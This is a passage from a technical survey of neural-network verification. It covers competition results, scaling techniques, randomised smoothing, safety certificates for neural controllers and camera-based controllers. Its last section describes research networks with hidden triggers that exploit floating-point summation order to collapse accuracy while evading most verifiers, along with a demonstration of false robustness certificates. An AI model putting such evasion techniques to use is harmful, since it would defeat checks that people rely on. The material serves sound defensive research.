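| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

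Image classifiers trained only for accuracy score above 95% on CIFAR-10. Training for a distance of 2/255 lowers this to about 84%, and training for 8/255 lowers it to 57%, although a change of 8/255 is still hard for a person to see. For most uses, that would be a large loss of accuracy in exchange for a guarantee about tiny changes to pixels. The proofs also apply only to these test images, so someone has to run the verifier again for each new photograph, and even then it can prove only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

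Certified training has not removed the need for heavy computation either. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries after spending about 35 days of computing time on them. The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the verifier proved robustness on 60.28% of queries for the wide CIFAR-10 network and 66.04% for the standard one. But if every query that timed out were in fact robust, the wide network would be ahead, with 74.61% against 72.62%.

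## How large a network can be verified today

The verification competition that supplied the ACAS Xu and certified-training results is also the broadest test of how far these methods scale. In July 2026 its organisers ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 queries in 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the queries. But nearly a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to how large a network can be verified.

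### The rules and the ranking

Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team could choose 64 processor cores without a graphics processor, or fewer cores with one. The eight highest-ranked tools all used the same type of machine, which has a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Each benchmark's proposers set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds per query for the sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network.

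Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and received none for a timeout. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

| Rank | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
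| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored within 3% of the winner. SuperSimple, the deliberately simple program without branching, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, partly because it ran without a graphics processor.

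In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eight more main benchmarks, so the total scores for the two years aren't comparable. But all 16 earlier benchmarks returned in 2026, some of them revised. On those 16, α,β-CROWN had little room left to improve and answered 2,615 of 2,709 queries, up from 2,575. PyRAT rose from 2,092 to 2,385 after its team switched to a machine with a graphics processor, while NeuralSAT fell from 2,437 to 2,319.

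The larger change was in which benchmarks the teams were willing to attempt. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it. Seven benchmarks moved from a secondary track in 2025 to the main track in 2026, including the vision transformers and the largest image network.

### Why parameter count misleads

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on 11 of the benchmarks, ordered from the largest network to the smallest. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary in a query.

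| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| Synthetic lattice networks | 0.02–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
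| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small images, short time limits | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 84% |
| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% |

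α,β-CROWN answered every query on ten of the other 13 benchmarks. On the remaining three, it answered 98% of queries in a set designed to expose unsound verifiers, 92% in object detection and 63% in certified training.

The winning verifier had less trouble with VGG-16, an image classifier and the largest network in the table, than with the vision transformers, which are almost 2,000 times smaller. The 18 VGG-16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing every colour value in the picture. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. When only one pixel can change, the values inside the network barely move, so few units can switch on or off and the verifier has little to split. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the square of possible inputs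 into small pieces and never split a unit. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The vision transformers are harder to verify, although they are small. One has two layers and the other three, each with three attention heads (parts that decide which patches of the image to combine), and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The queries allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 unanswered after 100 seconds each.

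Attention is harder to verify than an ordinary layer partly because it multiplies two changing values together, while an ordinary layer multiplies changing values by fixed weights. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, any linear upper bound on ab must be at least 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting a ReLU unit into its on and off cases removes its error, but splitting the range of a or b only shrinks the error.

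A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, at about one second each. This result may be unreliable, because the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong. A false proof would also be hard to notice here, because the proposers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Leaving out ACT's result would not change the overall ranking.

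### Who chose the queries

The proposers filtered most of the image sets, so the percentages of answered queries would probably be higher on unfiltered images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. The certified-training set has 60 queries, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed on with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

The choice of benchmarks probably also makes the results look better than they would on networks picked by outsiders. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks, one of them with collaborators, and people who entered other tools proposed six more. Developers know what their tools can read, and few would vote for a benchmark that their own tool can't start on.

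A query counts as answered whether the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN answered 80% of the queries by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

### Bounding many cases at once

On a graphics processor, the leading tools can bound thousands of undecided cases in one batch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran ten rounds of branching at each of two batch sizes on a digit classifier with 256 units per layer. The verifier worked through 6,236 cases with a batch size of 512 and 49,888 with a batch size of 4,096, but peak memory rose from 212 to 1,537 megabytes.

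Batching makes each round more productive. Cutting planes, by contrast, reduce the number of cases. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real counterexample would satisfy but that some solutions of the simplified problem violate. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has units 1 and 2 on and unit 3 off. In terms of the on/off switches s from the mixed-integer encoding, every counterexample must then satisfy

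s₁ + s₂ − s₃ ≤ 1.

The inequality excludes the forbidden combination, which gives 2, and fractional solutions near it, such as s₁ = s₂ = 0.9 and s₃ = 0.1, which give 1.7. The verifier can add the inequality to all the remaining cases, so work done in one part of the search tightens the bounds elsewhere.

α,β-CROWN derives cuts like this from its own search, and NeuralSAT keeps a similar record of impossible combinations. The organisers score whole tools, so the competition gives no separate figure for how much the cuts contribute.

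### Verifying a network in blocks

CoVeNN, a 2025 method by Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer, divides one network into blocks and verifies them separately, so it never has to analyse the whole network at once. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, as the shields for the line of cars did. The verifier proves that the first block's outputs always stay within some set, then assumes this when it analyses the next block.

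Whether the proof succeeds depends on the choice of set. In the two-unit network from the previous section, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the proof for the first block shows only that z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2 and 2, the proof for the second block can show no more than y ≤ 4. But z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, so the first proof can also show that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. The second proof can then show that y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. In a large network, thousands of values may pass from one block to the next, and the method has to find the few relationships among them that the proof needs.

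### Using several graphics processors

A verifier usually has to fit all its data into the memory of one graphics processor, including the network's weights, the coefficient tables that CROWN builds as it works backwards, and the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways to split this memory load between two processors.

One method divides the calculation within each layer among several processors. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights occupy about 4 gigabytes, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. In deeper networks, the method uses plain intervals inside the divided parts, because exact bounds there would need much more communication between processors. This loosened some bounds by as much as 792 for a six-layer digit classifier. The looser bounds are still sound, but a verifier could prove very little with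 them.

The alternative is to store half the weights on each processor and reassemble each layer just before using it. This gives exactly the same bounds as using a single processor. It reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with layers of 4,096 or more units.

That saving disappears when the verifier starts to branch, because α-CROWN keeps a separate slope for each combination of unit, case in the batch and output requirement. In the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights saved no memory, and the communication added 4 megabytes. One of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks had about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes. Even a vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte of memory.

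More processors would help with memory only if the program also divided the slopes among them, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose as the next step. Smaller batches also save memory, but the verifier needs more rounds to check the same cases.

### Randomised smoothing

All these methods analyse the network's arithmetic, so the computation they need depends on its structure. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works on much larger ones, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to a modified classifier.

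The method adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in an image and runs the network on many noisy copies. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one that the network gives most often. Suppose this answer has a probability p of more than 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that it then stays the same after any change to the image whose Euclidean length is less than

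R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theorem holds because a slightly altered image produces almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so a small change can't change many of the network's answers.

For a large network, engineers have to estimate p from samples. If the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "dog", then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, by the zero-failure calculation used for the reactor software. With σ = 0.25 and colour values between 0 and 1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is still only about 0.95.

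The same radius covers a smaller uniform change in a larger image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a change of length ε√3,072, or about 55ε. A radius of 0.62 therefore covers a change of nearly 3/255 in every value. In an image with 150,528 values, it covers only about 0.4/255, which is less than one brightness step.

The uncertainty comes only from estimating p. If the estimate is right, the guarantee holds for every change within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses. Statistical model checking gives no such protection, because it covers only situations drawn at random.

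The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so engineers have to deploy that classifier, which runs the network many times for each image. They also have to choose how much noise to add. More noise can give a larger radius, but it hides detail the network needs to classify the image correctly.

Some competition entries also use statistical guarantees. NNV and n2v include conformal prediction, which bounds a network's outputs with a stated probability and handles large networks better than their exact methods do. A correct answer earns ten points whichever method produced it, so a property that the competition counts as proved may have only a probabilistic guarantee.

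## Proving that a neural controller keeps a physical system safe

In a closed loop, the network's output affects the state it receives as input next. A proof about the network alone covers only part of one pass around the loop, and the same network can be safe in one system and dangerous in another.

Suppose a cart is x metres from the middle of a track, and once a second a network chooses a correction u. The network has two ReLU units and computes

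u = 0.1·ReLU(−x) − 0.1·ReLU(x) = −0.1x,

so it always pushes the cart towards the middle. On a level track, the next position is x′ = x + u + w = 0.9x + w, where w is a disturbance such as wind. Now suppose the track runs over the top of a hill, so that without a correction the cart's distance from the middle grows by 20% a second. The next position is then 1.2x + u + w, or 1.1x + w, and the cart rolls away. The network pushes towards the middle in both cases, but on the hill it doesn't push hard enough.

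Whether a system can be proved safe can also depend on how people respond to the controller. VerticalCAS, from the same family of collision avoidance systems as ACAS Xu, uses nine small networks to tell a pilot whether to climb or descend, and most of its instructions leave the pilot a choice of accelerations. In one test, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends at 22.5 feet per second, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that two verifiers proved this for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation with the same networks for a pilot who picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

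### Following every reachable state

A verifier can analyse the loop by computing its reachable sets. It starts with R₀, the set of all allowed starting states. It then computes R₁, which contains every state the system can reach in one step under any allowed disturbance, then R₂ from R₁, and so on. If none of the sets up to R_k contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for k steps.

The cart on the level track starts within 0.1 metres of the middle, with |w| ≤ 0.05. If every position in one set is within r of the middle, every position in the next is within 0.9r + 0.05, so the radii are 0.1, 0.14, 0.176, 0.2084 and so on. After k steps the radius is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.9^k, which approaches 0.5 but never reaches it.

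These radii are exact because they come from the combined formula, 0.9x + w. With a larger network, a simple verifier bounds the network's output, then adds that bound to the bound on position. For positions within r, the correction is within 0.1r, so the next radius is r + 0.1r + 0.05. This is too large because it pairs a cart at x = 0.1 with the correction meant for a cart at −0.1. The same kind of error loosens interval bounds inside a network.

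| Steps | Exact radius | Radius when the network is bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 0.264 | 0.466 |
| 10 | 0.361 | 1.056 |
| 20 | 0.451 | 3.537 |

If the track ends one metre from the middle, the looser method can't prove the cart safe for ten steps, even though the cart always stays within 0.5 metres of the middle.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error and distinguish it from multi-step error, which comes from how the verifier stores reachable sets between steps. With two or more state variables, a reachable set can be tilted or curved. The verifier covers it with a simpler shape, such as a group of grid cells, which adds states the system can't reach, and these extra states spread further at the next step. In their illustration,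 the true set after two steps is a curved triangle smaller than three cells, but the simple method marks all nine cells in the picture as reachable.

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by bounding the network and the equations of motion together, which keeps each correction tied to the state that produced it. They reduce multi-step error by copying several passes of the loop into one long network, so the verifier simplifies the set only once every few steps. They can't do this for a whole run because the long network soon becomes too hard to analyse.

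Grid cells can also let the verifier prove a bound that holds forever. Suppose it rounds the cart's radius up to the next multiple of 0.1 after each step. The radii become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the next is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. Since the set has stopped growing, the cart stays within 0.5 forever. The exact radii never stop growing, so computing them step by step would never prove this bound.

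### Twelve benchmark systems

The annual ARCH competition has a category for control loops that contain neural networks. In 2026 it had four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and twelve benchmarks. Three of the tools describe reachable sets with polynomials, which follow a curved set more closely than boxes do. The table shows how many seconds each of those three took to prove selected requirements. A dash means no proof.

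| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | – | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | – | – | – |
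| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – |

Ten of the twelve benchmarks were settled by at least one tool, although for VerticalCAS the tools replaced the pilot's free choice with a fixed rule. Some of the answers were counterexamples. Within seven seconds, three tools found a violation in the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables. The "more robust" double pendulum controller also violated its requirement, which was stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller.

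Docking remained unsolved. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 plus an allowance that grows with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The small margin probably matters too, because the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396 and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation makes the proof fail. JuliaReach did find a proof when its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

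The other open case is CartPole, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds of motion has to follow it through 500 decisions, and errors can build up at each one. CORA completed the proof only with each starting range cut to 40% of its original width, and it took 227 seconds.

A tool can also split the starting set and analyse the pieces separately, but this brings back state explosion. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds with a different way of representing sets. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

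Training had a large effect on verification time. The two navigation networks have the same shape and task, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times faster. That network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

A safety proof also depends on the controller's timing. Most of the tools model a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. Three tools proved the single pendulum safe under this assumption. The fourth, immrax, models a network that responds continuously, and its analysis showed that the pendulum then misses the required range. A proof for one version therefore does not apply to a system that uses the other.

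None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the networks that tools can verify in isolation. Progress has also been slower than in the competition for isolated networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools on the same twelve benchmarks as the 2026 round. Four of those tools returned in 2026, with essentially unchanged results. The main improvement was in speed, as a rewrite of JuliaReach's libraries cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

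### Certificates that hold for all time

Most reachability proofs cover a fixed period. A certificate can cover all time, and checking it involves only a single step of the system. For the cart on the level track, take the set of positions with |x| ≤ 1. From any position in it,

|x′| ≤ 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.95 < 1,

so the cart never leaves the set, no matter how long it runs. Such a set is an invariant. To prove safety, an invariant has to meet three conditions:

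- it contains every starting state;
- from any state in it, every possible next state is also in it;
- it contains no unsafe state.

The vancomycin proof has the same structure, and its invariant is the set of concentrations up to C_safe. The states that a zero-risk shield preserves also form an invariant. An invariant can be much larger than the set of states the system reaches, but not every set is an invariant. For example, the set |x| ≤ 0.3 is not, because a cart at 0.3 can move to 0.32.

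With many state variables, an invariant is usually easier to define through a function. A barrier function B is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. The states with B ≤ 0 then form the invariant. For the cart, B(x) = x² − 1 works. When time is continuous, there are no steps, so the last condition instead requires B to be decreasing wherever B = 0, under every allowed disturbance.

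Proving that the cart gets back to the middle takes a Lyapunov function V, since a barrier function doesn't show this. V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step that begins away from the target. Without wind, V(x) = x² works for the cart, since V(x′) = 0.81x². With wind, x² is certain to decrease only while |x| > 0.5, so it proves that the cart approaches the region within half a metre of the middle, but not that it settles at 0. In most real systems, V decreases only within some region around the target. Engineers then look for a level c such that V decreases everywhere in the set V(x) ≤ c, and the guarantee covers starts inside that set.

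All of this relies on the limit |w| ≤ 0.05. If gusts follow a normal distribution, there is no largest gust, and sooner or later one will push the cart off any track. A proof can then only bound the probability of failure. The usual tool is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose V is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and satisfies

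E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x)

at every other state. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is at most V(x₀). A gambler at a fair table is in the same position. Starting with 10 pence and unable to borrow, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of reaching a pound, because otherwise the average winnings would exceed the stake.

Let the cart's gusts have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and try V(x) = x². The expected next value is 0.81x² + 0.0001. Near the middle this is slightly more than x², so V isn't a supermartingale, but it never grows by more than 0.0001 per step on average. Adding this growth to the bound gives

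P(leaving the track within T steps) ≤ x₀² + 0.0001·T.

From x₀ = 0.1, the bound is 2% for 100 steps and 11% for 1,000, but for 10,000 steps it exceeds 100% and is useless. The real probability is far smaller, since in the long run these gusts typically move the cart only about two centimetres from the middle. A better V would prove a much tighter bound, but finding one is part of the work. The certificates that Žikelić and colleagues trained for their nine-room floor are supermartingales whose expected value must also keep falling until the agent reaches its goal.

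### Training a certificate and checking it

A certificate is hard to find but much easier to check, so researchers often train a neural network to be the certificate. A training program produces a candidate that satisfies the conditions on a set of example states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, that state is added to the examples and training resumes. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid.

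For the cart, the first candidate might be the set |x| ≤ 0.3. It fails because the verifier finds that a cart at 0.3 can move to 0.32. The next candidate, |x| ≤ 0.4, fails because a cart at 0.4 can move to 0.41. A third, |x| ≤ 0.6, passes because a cart at 0.6 moves to at most 0.59. Training used two examples, but the last check covers every position in the set.

The loop may also run forever. The network may be too small to represent a valid certificate, the training may be poor, or the system may be unsafe, and a growing list of counterexamples doesn't show which is the cause.

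In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues apply this loop to computer chip designs. Their network assigns each state a whole number, and the states whose number is at or below a threshold form an invariant. Within the invariant, the number never rises, and it falls each time the chip passes through a state that must not recur forever. The number can't fall forever, so the chip eventually stops visiting those states. In their small example, a counter has to keep a signal on until the count reaches 60. The network's number starts at 61 and falls by one at each tick.

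Both sets of examples start empty, so all the training data comes from counterexamples. If no choice of weights fits the examples, the program enlarges the network. Giacobbe and colleagues tested the program on a suite of 634 tasks. On tasks that needed both an invariant and a falling number, it beat the leading model checkers on 61% and was at least 10,000 times faster on 27%. On tasks that needed only an invariant, it was no faster than the best existing tools.

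Physical systems are harder to verify because their states vary continuously, so the verifier has to cover infinitely many of them. According to *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), early work relied on general-purpose logic solvers and mixed-integer programming, while more recent methods use bound propagation with branch and bound. Many of these methods train the controller and its Lyapunov function together, so the controller can change to make the proof easier.

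To use a standard network verifier, developers combine the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate in one network. Its input is a state, and its outputs show whether the certificate's conditions hold at that state. The main verification competition has two benchmarks of this type. One, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. Each query covers the entire bounded state space, unlike a robustness query.

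For each task, cersyve's developers supply two certificates, one with only initial training and one they also fine-tuned. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT answered all 12 queries, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Presumably the fine-tuned certificates passed and the others failed. SuperSimple, which does not use branching, found all six counterexamples but no proofs.

The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, was much harder for most tools. It uses a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. For each query, a tool must determine whether the stability conditions hold wherever c₁ < V(x) < c₂. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and trained its networks.

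As Ladner and colleagues explain, the LSNC-ReLU proofs use a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations of motion, not the equations themselves. The proposers replaced the equations so that verifiers wouldn't have to handle sines and cosines. The proofs would also hold for the equations if someone bounded the network's error and the certificate had enough margin to absorb it. For example, the cart's invariant |x| ≤ 1 has a margin of 0.05, so it would still hold if the predicted position were off by up to 0.05.

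### Replacing the camera with a generator

The controllers so far have read the state directly. When a controller uses a camera, the proof must also account for which images each state can produce, and nobody has an equation for that. The view from one spot on a runway changes with the light, the weather and the skid marks.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its right wing. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) The aircraft's state is its distance p from the centre line in metres and its heading error θ. The network estimates both from an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image, and a fixed rule uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

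One approach replaces the camera with a second network, called a generator, trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two numbers that represent everything else that affects the image. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough for existing verification methods.

They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell across all values of the two extra numbers, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. They also proved that, from most starting states, the aircraft never leaves the runway. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near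 the edge and pointed outwards.

The theorem covers every image the generator can produce and no others. To see how much this leaves out, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. The distances exposed a bad alternative generator, which drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. But a small distance is weak evidence for safety, since a network can give very different outputs for two nearly identical images. The training images also all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to later work.

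The generator also drew flawed images when the extra numbers were close to −1 or 1, so the team restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8. This was sensible and hardly changed the measured distances, but it means the theorem doesn't cover 36% of the possible combinations. The proof also covers unrealistic cases, because it lets the extra numbers change at every step, as if the paint on the runway could change from one moment to the next.

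Analysing the joined network is no longer the hard part of the taxiing problem. In 2026, nine tools answered all 60 of the verification competition's queries about this network. Cai and colleagues also obtained tighter reachable sets for the closed loop by bounding several steps together; the earlier method's final set was 175% larger.

They then moved to a harder problem, in which a car must brake before hitting a stationary obstacle. The car's camera images have up to 24 times as many values as the aircraft's, and the earlier method couldn't prove any starting state safe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) went further on the same problem. Both teams divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells.

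| Image model | Analysis by | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Much of the improvement came from working backwards. The verifier computes all the states from which a crash is still possible in the remaining time and shows that the car can't be in any of them. This proved 3,774 cells safe.

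Most of the violations would probably occur with any controller, so they are weak evidence of a fault in the network. With the benchmark's braking constants, a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop under full braking. By the same calculation, a crash is unavoidable from about 32% of the starting states, and the analysis found violations in 35% of the cells.

The colour world model is a new type of generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. In an ordinary generator, a range of the extra inputs has no clear meaning. The new model also reproduces unseen images better, scoring 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the earlier colour generator. But Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee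 links the model to a camera.

Their colour result also uses a simpler vision network than the original benchmark does, because attention layers remain hard to bound. In about ten GPU-hours they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. The simpler network's distance estimates are less accurate, with an average error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the original.

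## When a proof meets the deployed machine

The braking and taxiing proofs apply to functions computed exactly, but the vehicle's program rounds its results, so the proofs may not hold for that program. A proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug, or stop applying because the vehicle meets conditions outside the environment model.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks in this field run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), neighbouring numbers in this format are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The order of a sum can then change its result:

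(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

A neural network mostly computes long sums, and the order in which it adds the terms depends on the processor and the software library. The order can differ between two runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025) attributes this partly to variation in how the hardware schedules parallel work.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that exploit these differences. They took a classifier for handwritten digits and inserted a neuron that adds up constants. Their hardest version, in its 32-bit form, computes

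1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, with 512 ones.

Adding the terms from left to right gives 512. If the program starts with 2²⁴ instead, the sum is 0 because rounding removes each 1 as it is added. A sum of 0 switches on a hidden part of the network that reduces accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

They made five such networks, two that react to the number of bits and three that react to the order of addition. On one graphics processor, the order-sensitive network with the easiest trigger scored 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them ten at a time. The team tried the three order-sensitive networks in eight set-ups, then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images.

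| Trigger | Set-ups in which it fired | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | all with the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, intermediate | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Many verifiers already allow for rounding errors by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. This covers only the errors that arise in the order the verifier uses for addition. The hardest sum is exactly 512 at every precision when added from left to right, so both bounds are 512 and exclude the 0 that another order produces. Starting with 2²⁴ would give bounds of 0 and 1,024, which include both results. But a verifier can't simply pick the worst order, because Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

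As a remedy, they consider holding the deployment fixed, so that every run adds numbers in the same order, with the same precision and rounding rule. If the verifier's bounds follow those choices exactly, the bounds hold for the deployed network. They haven't built such a verifier, though some of the pieces exist. *TAO* mentions a tool, FPRev, that works out the order in which existing software and hardware add numbers. It also mentions libraries that force a reproducible order, but these are considerably slower and take considerable engineering work. Even with such a verifier, a proof would cover only one version of the software on one type of chip, and a routine library update could invalidate it.

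### How much rounding matters in practice

The hidden triggers need an attacker who controls the weights and knows a good deal about the target machine. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the danger for ordinary networks too. He tested a robustness checker that other researchers had formally verified and that computes in exact fractions, so only the network itself rounds. The checker uses the gap m between the winning class's score and another class's score. If moving the input by a distance of 1 can change that gap by at most L, the answer is stable for all changes up to ε when

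m > L·ε.

Murray found inputs with false guarantees for three normally trained image networks, but only for changes of length between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people had used to evaluate these networks (0.141 to 0.3), his search found no false guarantee for any test image.

He then changed the digit classifier by adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors that are big compared with the true scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The checker still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and at least 24 of those approvals were false. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of change, at least 370 approvals, or 7.9% of them, were false.

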